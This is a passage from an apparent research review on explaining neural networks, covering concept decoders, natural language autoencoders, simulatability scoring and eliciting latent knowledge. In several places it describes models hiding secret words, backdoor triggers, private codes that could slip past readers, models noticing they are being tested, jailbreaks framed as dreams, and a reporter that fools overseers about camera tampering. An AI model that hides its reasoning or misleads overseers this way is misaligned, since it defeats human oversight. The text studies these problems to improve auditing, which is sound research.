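Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, split the explainer in two, so that the part that reads the activation never sees the question. This part, the encoder, has 32,768 concepts, each a direction in the target's activation space. It scores how strongly each concept is present in an activation a, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

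a′ = W_emb × TopK(W_enc × a + b)

W_enc and b are the learned parameters that produce the scores, and W_emb converts the shortened list into a form that the decoder can take as input. The decoder is a copy of the target with a small set of extra weights. It receives a′ and a question, but not the original activation. Suppose the moderator's activation scores 7 for insults, 5 for laughter and 2 for sport. If the encoder kept only the top two concepts, the decoder would receive insults and laughter, but not sport.

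The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. The target reads 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations from the last 16, and the decoder uses the result to predict the next 16 tokens. The encoder then stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as the user's job. Huang and colleagues left gender and age out of this training and used them as a test. After training on at least 36 million tokens of web text, the pair did about as well as a LatentQA explainer that was given the full activations.

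The encoder can't pass on a whole activation through 16 concepts, but the decoder can still learn to use a concept in a way that its description doesn't convey. Huang and colleagues had a model write each description from the passages that activate the concept most, as is done for other features. In one example, the target took a user to be a man, and the relevant concepts were described as being about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder had apparently learned to use men's names as a sign of gender, which would be hard to guess from the descriptions alone.

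An auditor can at least check the decoder's answers against the list. Llama 3.1 8B often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, its answers mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and the list included date concepts in over 90%. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons for dates corrects the error, so the decoder was probably right. The decoder also gave legal liability as the reason for about half of Llama's refusals of harmful requests, and a related concept was active in 48 of 50 cases. This is weaker evidence because that concept's description also covers full stops and future events.

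The limit of 16 concepts sometimes removes information the auditor needs. For one way of tricking Llama into giving dangerous instructions, removing the limit more than tripled how often the decoder identified what Llama was about to do. But for another, which presents the instructions as part of a dream, the version with 16 concepts identified this half the time, while the other methods did so less than 30% of the time.

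### Rebuilding the activation from words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are the closest of these systems to the 2022 proposal. The verbaliser describes a single activation in up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reconstructor corresponds to the proposal's learner, except that it copies an activation instead of imitating behaviour. The forum objection applies in full here, because a description written in code would earn a perfect score if the reconstructor could rebuild the activation perfectly from it.

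*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a natural language autoencoder uses the English description itself as the code, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features get their labels after the features have been learned.

The training aims to minimise the reconstruction loss L, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

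L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the real activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the target, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. For open models, training repeats four steps:

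1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the ones that gave the smallest errors.
4. Ordinary supervised learning moves the reconstructor's output closer to the real activation.

A copy of the target has not been trained to read an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the text up to that point, giving the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words. The first descriptions are therefore based on Claude's guesses about what another model is attending to.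 The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the training steps increased FVE by roughly the same amount. Raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 580 GPU-hours. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a model more than twice that size in 90 hours on a somewhat newer GPU.

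The warm start is also the main protection against a private code. In some early runs without it, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE rose, as we would expect if a private code were developing. With the warm start and a penalty on large changes in wording, the descriptions stayed readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then paraphrased them, changed the order of their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the descriptions probably didn't rely much on a private code. The verbaliser can't copy the whole input, because the training passages were longer than its descriptions, but it sometimes quotes sentences word for word.

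A good reconstruction does not guarantee a useful description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers validate released autoencoders by their fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same measure that training improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran separate tests on autoencoders they trained for Qwen3-8B. All the scores improved sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, the descriptions became less likely to reveal the method behind a maths answer or the period when a book was written, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding an activation may crowd out details useful to an auditor.

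They also tried adding a reward for true statements about the text. Applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Applying it only in 50 extra rounds at the end made the checkable statements substantially more accurate without much harm to the other scores. Separately, they gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, which made it better at finding information that appears mainly in early layers.

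An auditor can use an autoencoder without asking a question, so it can reveal things the auditor would never have asked about. A verbaliser trained further on LatentQA's data can also answer questions, and it did so better than a plain copy of the target trained on the same data. But a model trained only to reproduce the preceding text was often just as good and took less compute to train.

### Turning weights into a program

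In the approach closest to producing literal rules, a model reads a network's weights and writes a program. RASP is a small programming language designed to match what a transformer can compute, and a tool called Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. One researcher generated random RASP programs, used Tracr to compile each into a small transformer, and trained a second transformer, the decompiler, to write the program from the weights. Every training example had a known correct answer because its weights were compiled from a known program.

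After training on about 550,000 examples, the decompiler reproduced the original program exactly 26% of the time. Its program behaved the same way as the original 73% of the time, though some of these programs were written differently, for example with two independent lines swapped.

This result is much better than any English description has achieved, but the problem was also much easier. The weights Tracr produces are mostly zeros, with the rest in neat patterns, while the weights of an ordinary trained network look almost random. The decompiler was about 1,000 times the size of the networks it could read. At that ratio, a decompiler for an 8-billion-parameter model would have 8 trillion parameters. RASP is also a low-level language, so a program for a large model could be nearly as hard to understand as the weights.

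### Which model should do the explaining?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a copy of the target makes a better explainer than a more capable model. They trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, using existing descriptions of sparse autoencoder features as the correct answers. They then tested the explainers on new features and, without further training, on full activations.

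In the table, the feature score is a language model's rating of how well the new description matches the existing one. The activation score is a simulation score like OpenAI's. Both are out of 100.

| Explainer | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
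| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the nearest known description | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama 3.1 70B is far more capable than the target, yet on full activations it did worse than a program that looked up the most similar feature and copied its description. Its activations are longer lists of numbers than the target's, so it needs a learned conversion to read them. In the "aligned" row, Li and colleagues trained this conversion in advance to match the two models' activations on the same text, which recovered much of the lost performance. Close relatives of the target did about as well as the target itself, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from a model explaining itself.

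A copy of the target also needs fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its own.

Li and colleagues found the same advantage with questions about behaviour. They added a hint, such as "Hint: B", to multiple-choice questions and trained explainers to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen without this training scored 8.9%, so it could not reliably predict its own answers just by being asked.

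A copy of the target or a closely related model is the sensible choice for reading activations, and the oracles, the concept decoder and the autoencoders all use one. A stronger model can still do text-only tasks, such as turning descriptions into rules.

Training a new explainer for every model would take a lot of compute, but fine-tuned versions of a model may not each need their own. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on the original model loses little FVE (fraction of variance explained) on lightly fine-tuned versions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to 12 models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The verbalisers' descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

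A verbaliser made from a copy of the target may share the target's blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. If the target can't describe the trigger, the verbaliser may not be able to either.

### From one activation to a rule

Most of these systems describe one activation at a time, or a short sequence from a single text. "The writer is teasing a friend" might be a good description of the moderator's activations on one comment, but it is not a rule about which comments the moderator approves. To get a rule, researchers have to collect many descriptions and look for a pattern.

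These explainers often make false claims, so researchers can start by sampling several answers about the same activation. Bauer and colleagues asked one such explainer, an oracle, for a model's secret word, and a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and the oracle was right in 94.3% of them.

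Descriptions from different points in the same text can also support one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions from several of them. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B between four and eight descriptions from random points in a text and asked it for the native language of an essay's writer, the age of a blog's author or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself.

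Describing the activations at every token is impractical, because at 500 tokens per description, a 10,000-token transcript would need 5 million tokens of description. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This made a secret word harder to find, because the signal was concentrated at the start of the model's reply. Averaging helped when the model had invented a record over a longer passage, provided the averaged stretch was no longer than that passage.

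The next step is to turn the descriptions into countable labels. To detect whether a model suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of its response. A grader read each description, and a single positive was enough to flag the transcript. The share of transcripts flagged depends heavily on the number of tokens. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compare rates between kinds of transcript and do not treat a rate as a probability.

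An engineer could do the same with the comment moderator. Suppose the descriptions mention friendly teasing for 30 of 40 approved insults but only 5 of 60 rejected ones. A language model given the descriptions and decisions might propose the rule "It approves an insult when the writer is teasing." But the laughing emoji may be what changes the decision, as in the earlier experiment, even if the activation also contains information about teasing.

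With an autoencoder, researchers can test this by editing the description. For the couplet about the rabbit and the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description and changed related words to match. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the target's own activation at the end of the first line. In about half the attempts, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house". The engineer could similarly change "teasing" to "serious" and see whether the moderator rejects the insult.

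Rules also have to predict what happens when the input changes, and activation explainers are weak at this. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others that tested whether several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, could predict if an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None did better than a method that read only the transcript. Li and colleagues' explainers could predict the effect of removing a hint, but they had trained on thousands of examples of that edit. The engineer can use the descriptions to decide which comments to try on the moderator, but still has to run it to find out which decisions change.

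## How is a set of rules scored against the target?

After the engineer runs the comment moderator on a new batch of comments, the obvious score for a set of rules is the share of the moderator's decisions that the rules predict correctly. Unlike the correlation score for a neuron or the reconstruction score for an activation, this score concerns the whole network's behaviour. It is easy to calculate, but a rule that explains almost nothing can still score above 90%.

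### Counting matches

Suppose the target rejects 100 of 1,000 new comments. A simulator applies the rule "It rejects comments that insult a person" and predicts 90 rejections, 70 of which are correct.

| | Target rejects | Target approves |
|---|---|---|
| Rule predicts rejection | 70 | 20 |
| Rule predicts approval | 30 | 880 |

The three usual scores are:

fidelity = matching predictions / all comments = (70 + 880) / 1,000 = 95%

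precision = correctly predicted rejections / all predicted rejections = 70 / 90 = 78%

recall = correctly predicted rejections / all the target's rejections = 70 / 100 = 70%

A fidelity of 95% is only five percentage points above that of the rule "It approves everything", which reaches 90% because the target approves 900 of the 1,000 comments. That rule has a recall of zero because it identifies none of the comments the target doesn't approve. Precision and recall are more informative here because neither counts the 880 easy approvals.

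Precision and recall have to be considered together. "It rejects comments containing the word 'idiot'" might have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, while "It rejects anything unfriendly" might have high recall and low precision. The F1 score combines the two, and is 0.74 for the insult rule. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a different combination for uneven classes, the square root of recall times specificity, where specificity is the share of the target's approvals that the rule predicts. The insult rule scores √(0.70 × 0.98) = 0.83, and "It approves everything" scores 0 because its recall is 0.

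### The target's answer or the right answer

All of these scores count the target's decision as correct, so a rule that predicts one of the target's mistakes gains fidelity but loses accuracy. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction: Using Neural Networks or for Neural Networks?*, called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. He argued that the score should leave out accuracy when the goal is to understand the network, and leave out fidelity when the network is only used to find good rules.

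When the target is usually right, a language model can often agree with it without being given a rule, so it is easy to overestimate how much a rule adds. Suppose the site's human moderators would have decided 60 of the 1,000 comments differently from the target. A language model that knows nothing about the target, but judges the comments as those moderators would, agrees with the target on 940. With the insult rule it agrees on 950, so the rule has added one percentage point.

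This difference is the simulatability gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide it by the largest gain that was possible, which gives the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the insult rule, the NSG is (0.95 − 0.94) / (1 − 0.94) = 0.17, so the rule removed about a sixth of the simulator's errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation made no difference, and a negative value means it made the predictions worse.

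The gain is a net figure, so the rule might have helped the simulator predict 25 of the target's 60 mistakes while causing 15 new errors on other comments. An engineer looking for the target's faults would care a lot about those 25. If the test gave equal weight to the target's mistakes and its correct decisions, the rule would raise the simulator's score from 50% to 70%.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured gains of this kind with people. They had 32 trained undergraduates predict what a model would answer, before and after seeing explanations. One model judged film reviews and the other guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The design closed off several ways to get a good score without understanding the model:

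- The test cases were different from the explained cases, so an explanation could not give away an answer.
- In the baseline, students saw the same examples without explanations.
- The tests balanced cases where the model was right and wrong, so guessing the true answer did not help.
- Students had to predict every case, so a very narrow explanation got no advantage.

Few of the five explanation methods clearly improved students' predictions. LIME, which estimates how much each input affected a decision, raised their accuracy on the income data by about 11 points, with a margin of error of 9. No method clearly helped with the film reviews. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how useful they were. For example, a combination of four methods was among the best rated but did not clearly improve predictions.

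### When the simulator does the task itself

Language models have mostly replaced students as simulators because the models are cheap, but they also contain much more knowledge about the tasks. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, examines how much four of these models rely on the explanations. The targets were ready-made classifiers that sorted film reviews by sentiment, news by topic, biographies by occupation and short messages by emotion, across six datasets. Each test used 20 texts for learning about the target and another 20 for predicting its output. The target had classified half of the 40 texts correctly and half incorrectly. The researchers repeated the test with 50 random selections of texts.

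In the most basic condition, the simulator received only a description of the task and the names of the classes. In the next, it also received the 20 learning texts with the target's predictions. The other conditions added one of three kinds of explanation: concepts extracted from the target's activations, weights showing which words mattered, or reasons written by another language model. The test texts never came with an explanation.

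Simulators given only the class names, and no information about the target, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Always giving the correct class would score 0.5, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the target's errors. Presumably ambiguous texts lead different models to the same wrong class.

Explanations added little to this. For three of the simulators, concepts generally raised the score by one to three points over the matching condition without them. Word weights reliably helped only one simulator, and written reasons did not reliably help any. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse on average with every kind of explanation.

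The researchers' shortcut hypothesis is that simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves and that explanations change only a few of their answers. The results on IMDB film reviews fit this hypothesis best. Given only the class names, every simulator matched the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time. In every condition, simulators matched the target only 45% to 53% of the time, about what they would get by ignoring the target.

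In another test, the simulators had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described the target's dentist class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave only evidence against the class, with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods scored 0.712. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator's own judgement is less useful. Explicitly telling the simulator to copy another classifier, even when its own answer would differ, generally lowered the scores.

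The explanations may have contained little useful information, so these results do not prove that the simulators ignored them. The simulators were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. A stronger simulator might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at doing the task on its own.

### Explanations that leak the answer

Hiding the class names is one way to stop the simulator from doing the task itself. The engineer could call the moderator's decisions "Class 0" and "Class 1", so that the simulator has to work out what each one means from the examples and explanations. But an explanation that only identifies Class 1 as rejection can still score well, even though it doesn't describe how this target decides, because the simulator can go back to moderating comments as it normally would.

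*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tests a baseline whose "explanation" of each class is just the class's real name. When the class names were visible, this baseline was about 0.002 better than no explanation, a negligible gain. When the names were hidden, it beat every real method, with an average lead of 0.022 over the best of them and 0.138 over no explanation. Banning class names from explanations would not stop them from revealing the class, since "D.D.S." and "teeth" identify a dentist just as well.

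Explanations of single cases can leak the answer more directly. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, give the example of a multiple-choice question about what runners might suffer if they push themselves too hard. An explanation that such runners are likely to be exhausted gives away the answer "exhaustion". They estimate that even explanations written by people leaked the answer 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

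They therefore check whether a simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. This divides the cases into leaking and non-leaking groups, and the final score is the plain average of the two groups' gains:

LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

Suppose 900 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 points, while 100 do not leak and lower it by 2. The ordinary gain is 8.8 points, but the leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is 4.

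### Predicting what happens when the input changes

An explanation of one decision should also help predict decisions in similar cases. If the moderator rejects "You're an idiot" and the explanation is that the comment insults a person, a reader will expect the moderator to reject "You're a moron" too. Counterfactual simulatability is how well a simulator can use an explanation to predict the target's decisions on altered inputs like this one.

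Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to explanations that language models write for their own answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, it should also say that penguins can fly. A language model wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and people or GPT-4 then worked out what answer the explanation implied, if any. The two scores use only the questions with an implied answer:

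precision = share of these questions where the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions that needed several facts. In one case, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then said that pork belly was not hard to find. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the score does detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012). Chen and colleagues did not measure how well a simulator would have done without the explanation, so the 80% includes any answers it could have guessed anyway.

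Hong and Roth (2026) did make that comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using two simulators and several ways of altering a question. Explanations raised the weaker simulator's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger simulator gained less mainly because it already predicted more answers correctly without explanations. The type of alteration that produced the largest gain also differed between the two simulators. A reported gain of 15 points therefore means little without the name of the simulator and a description of the test questions.

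Invented alterations can also be unrealistic, such as a patient with an impossible combination of symptoms. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by using pairs of real records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as simulators. Explanations increased the simulators' accuracy by 4 to 11 points, an NSG of 0.11 to 0.37. The average NSG was 0.43 for a diabetes dataset but 0.06 for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

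For about 6% to 15% of explanations, all five simulators made a wrong prediction. In one of the car dilemmas, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

Mayne and colleagues also tried replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes were consistently less useful, but only slightly. For the GPT-5 family, for example, NSG fell from 0.36 to 0.32. Most of the gain came from information that another capable model could also provide, perhaps including which symptoms usually point to heart disease.

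### Scoring generated text

A news summary is much harder to predict than a yes-or-no answer, because two good summaries may not share a single sentence. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore break an explanation into separate points. For example, the explanation "my summaries include the key event and any direct quotations" contains two points. A new article is a fair test only if it contains both. Precision is the share of the points that appear in the model's summary of that article, so a summary with the event but no quotation scores 0.5.

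With human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. Part of this gap may come from the method. GPT-4 Turbo correctly broke down 96% of the summary explanations but only 57% of the medical ones, and only 52 of the 90 altered medical questions contained all the necessary points.

Even the high scores for news are hard to interpret, because Limpijankit and colleagues did not test a reader who had no explanation. Nearly any summary of a news article will mention the key event. The score also doesn't cover anything in the summary that the explanation left out.

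### Simulatability as a reward

If simulatability can be measured automatically, developers can also train a model to improve it. *Self-CTRL* does this with a language model's descriptions of itself. The model receives a general question, such as how it handles requests involving discrimination, and an actual request of that kind. It answers each without seeing its answer to the other. A scoring function rates how well the description and the behaviour match, and the rating serves as the reward for reinforcement learning.

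The reward can be used to train either the model's descriptions or its behaviour. Explanation training rewards descriptions that fit what the model already does, while behaviour training rewards responses that fit its earlier descriptions. Only explanation training can explain an existing target, because behaviour training changes the target.

The first experiment had a known correct answer. The researchers trained a model to produce flips of named coins, each with its own hidden probability of heads, then rewarded it for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips. R² measures how close the stated probabilities were to the true ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always stating the average. This training raised R² from −0.40 to 0.60 for coins whose probabilities the model had never been told. R² was 0.63 for ten more coins that were not used in this training.

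The second experiment used Llama 3.1 8B's rules for when it refuses a request. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted which of 400 borderline requests Llama would refuse, both with and without the rules. The NSG in the table comes from these two sets of predictions. Gemini also used the rules to write new requests that Llama should refuse, and the last column shows how often Llama refused them.

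| Training | NSG | Refused when the rules said so |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanations | 0.81 | 92% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% |

Behaviour training made the model safer, cutting the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. But the model's rules still predicted its behaviour poorly.

A model can also earn this reward by giving a vague description. In early attempts, descriptions were often reduced to "be safe", which is consistent with almost any response. The researchers then asked for specific conditions and used a jury of language models with different ethical outlooks, whose verdicts on a response should differ when the rule is vague. This only works if the model refuses some of the training requests. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly all of them, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one. The training can also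 miss rare behaviour, because it rewards a description only for fitting the responses the model gave.

Hase and Potts used a similar reward to train models' written reasoning. Some of their prompts contained a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and they rewarded reasoning from which a simulator could infer whether the hint had changed the answer. Training raised the simulator's score by about 35 points on these prompts, but by only 2 on more general follow-up questions. Large improvements may therefore be limited to the kind of change covered in training.

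### Long rules and vague rules

A rule summary can also get a high score by being very long. The engineer could write 100 rules, each quoting one of the 100 rejected comments in full. On those 1,000 comments the list has perfect fidelity, precision and recall. Testing it on the next 1,000 comments exposes the problem. Unless someone reposts one of the rejected comments, the list predicts no rejections, so its fidelity falls to about 90% and its recall to zero.

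Longer sets of rules do not always have higher fidelity on new comments. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* measured complexity by the number of rules and the average number of conditions in each. Across 25 classification problems, simpler sets of rules had higher fidelity. However, the simplest sets came from the simplest models, so this does not show that shortening the rules for a given model makes them more faithful. For a single target, a graph of fidelity against length is more useful because it shows how much each extra rule adds.

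Vagueness is harder to detect because a vague rule is short and does equally well on new comments. The rule "It rejects inappropriate comments" leaves the simulator to decide what is inappropriate. If the simulator judges as the human moderators would, it will agree with the target on 940 of the 1,000 comments, the same number as without any rule. Only the comparison with the no-rule condition shows that the rule added nothing.

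### A fair protocol

The authors of these studies mostly agree on what a fair test needs. For the comment moderator it would look like this:

1. **Finish the rules before choosing the test comments.** Use the target's decisions as the answers. If the target sometimes changes its decision on the same comment, run it repeatedly to find the highest score any rule could reach. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this kind of randomness limited one model's NSG to 0.78.
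2. **Include extra comments that the target gets wrong.** *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends this because it separates predicting the target from doing the task. The engineer should also report results on an ordinary sample, since the extra errors distort overall fidelity.
3. **Run the simulator under several conditions.** It should predict every comment with no rules, with example decisions only, and with the rules. If the test hides the names of the decisions, it also needs a dummy explanation that reveals only those names. Rules written for a different moderator are another useful control.
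4. **Use several simulators.** *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends favouring stronger models and reporting each one separately. If people will use the rules, some of the simulators should be people.
5. **Report more than fidelity.** The results should include precision and recall for rejections, the gain over the no-rule condition with its margin of error, the number of predictions that the rules made worse, and the length of the rules.

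*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also recommends using tasks that the simulator cannot already do well. An engineer who needs to explain a comment moderator can't choose the task, but Hase and Potts offer a partial solution. For their general follow-up questions, they kept only those where the target and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer. The engineer could similarly have the simulator moderate a large batch of comments without any rules, then test the rules only on comments where the simulator's decision differed from the target's, because the simulator's own judgement always mispredicts the target on those comments.

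## Does the explanation describe the target or the explainer's guess?

A simulator can predict many of the comment moderator's decisions by moderating the comments itself, and an explainer can take a similar shortcut. Most explainers are language models that have already learned why people reject comments. An explainer could produce the sentence "the target rejected this comment for insulting someone" either by finding that reason in the target's activations or by inferring what the comment was and giving the reason most people would expect.

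### What people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this problem with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then picks a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. But some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their footage would look just as good. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict what a tampered camera shows.

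To get at this knowledge, developers could add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the building.
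- The human simulator takes the predicted footage and gives the answer that a person watching it would give.

People label the training cases correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, which is when the developers most need a reporter. If people mislabel a training case, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces the mistake.

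An engineer who trained an explainer for the comment moderator would probably make many such mistakes. Suppose the target rejects a rude comment because "you" appears next to a harsh adjective. The engineer doesn't know this and labels the reason as "it insults a person". Training then rewards the explainer for repeating the engineer's theory of the target.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, later held a contest for solutions. *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. A reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among the many stories that fit the footage. One prize-winning proposal would force a system to make its predictions from the reporter's answers. A human simulator would then do badly because its answers would leave out information that people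 cannot see. Natural language autoencoders similarly reward a description when a reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.

None of this involves deception, although a capable explainer could also mislead people on purpose.

### Tests that the input alone can pass

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortcut in real explainers. They call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They used an existing benchmark with six kinds of question, such as which currency a country uses or which constellation a star belongs to.

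Li and colleagues tested two methods, LIT and Patchscopes. LIT trains an explainer on LatentQA's questions and gives it the activations from every token. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a copy of the target that hasn't had this training. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text and the question, with no activations.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
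| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had many attempts at each question and needed only one to contain the answer. LIT beat the baseline on some topics. For example, Llama named an athlete's sport 84% of the time with LIT and 76% from the text. Overall, though, a high score on this benchmark is no evidence that an explainer has found anything in the activations that isn't in the text.

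Li and colleagues also showed how an explainer could get these scores. They trained another model to recover the input text from Llama's activations, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama along with the question. This method matched or beat LIT on four of the six topics. Recovering the text and answering from general knowledge would be enough for most of the benchmark, though this does not prove that LIT works this way.

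To separate what the explainer reads in the target's activations from what it already knows, Li and colleagues built a test where the explainer knew things that the target did not. The explainer often answered from its own knowledge, as if the target had known the answer too. A copy of the target is usually best at reading its activations, but it also has the same general knowledge, so its guesses will often be right and nobody can tell them from readings. Using an unrelated model does not help yet. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored 20% or less on every topic.

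The secret-word tests of activation oracles avoid this problem, because the oracle can learn the word only from the activations.

### How often the claims are true

A description of an activation usually contains several claims about the text the target was processing, and anyone with the text can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for an autoencoder trained on Claude Opus 4.6, using a smaller Claude model to split the descriptions into claims and judge each one. Of the claims about the text's theme, 64% were true, compared with 28% of those naming a person, work or other entity and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records included a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions.

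They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens. Repetition is a useful sign, but the same verbaliser writes every description, so it can repeat its own guess. For example, if it associates Korean records with one famous chronicle, it may name that chronicle several times in a row.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found much higher rates in four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. The measure is strict because even a reasonable guess counts as unsupported if the text does not confirm it.

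A language model given only one of these descriptions could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also used pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a model who lent the book. Early in training, the model typically gave the right answer two to three times as much probability with the correct description as with the other sentence's description. After a few hundred more updates, the ratio had risen to between 3 and 11.

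In three autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, confabulation and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation between reconstruction and a combined index of the two problems ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training, so the increase may depend on the model or on how the problems were counted. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

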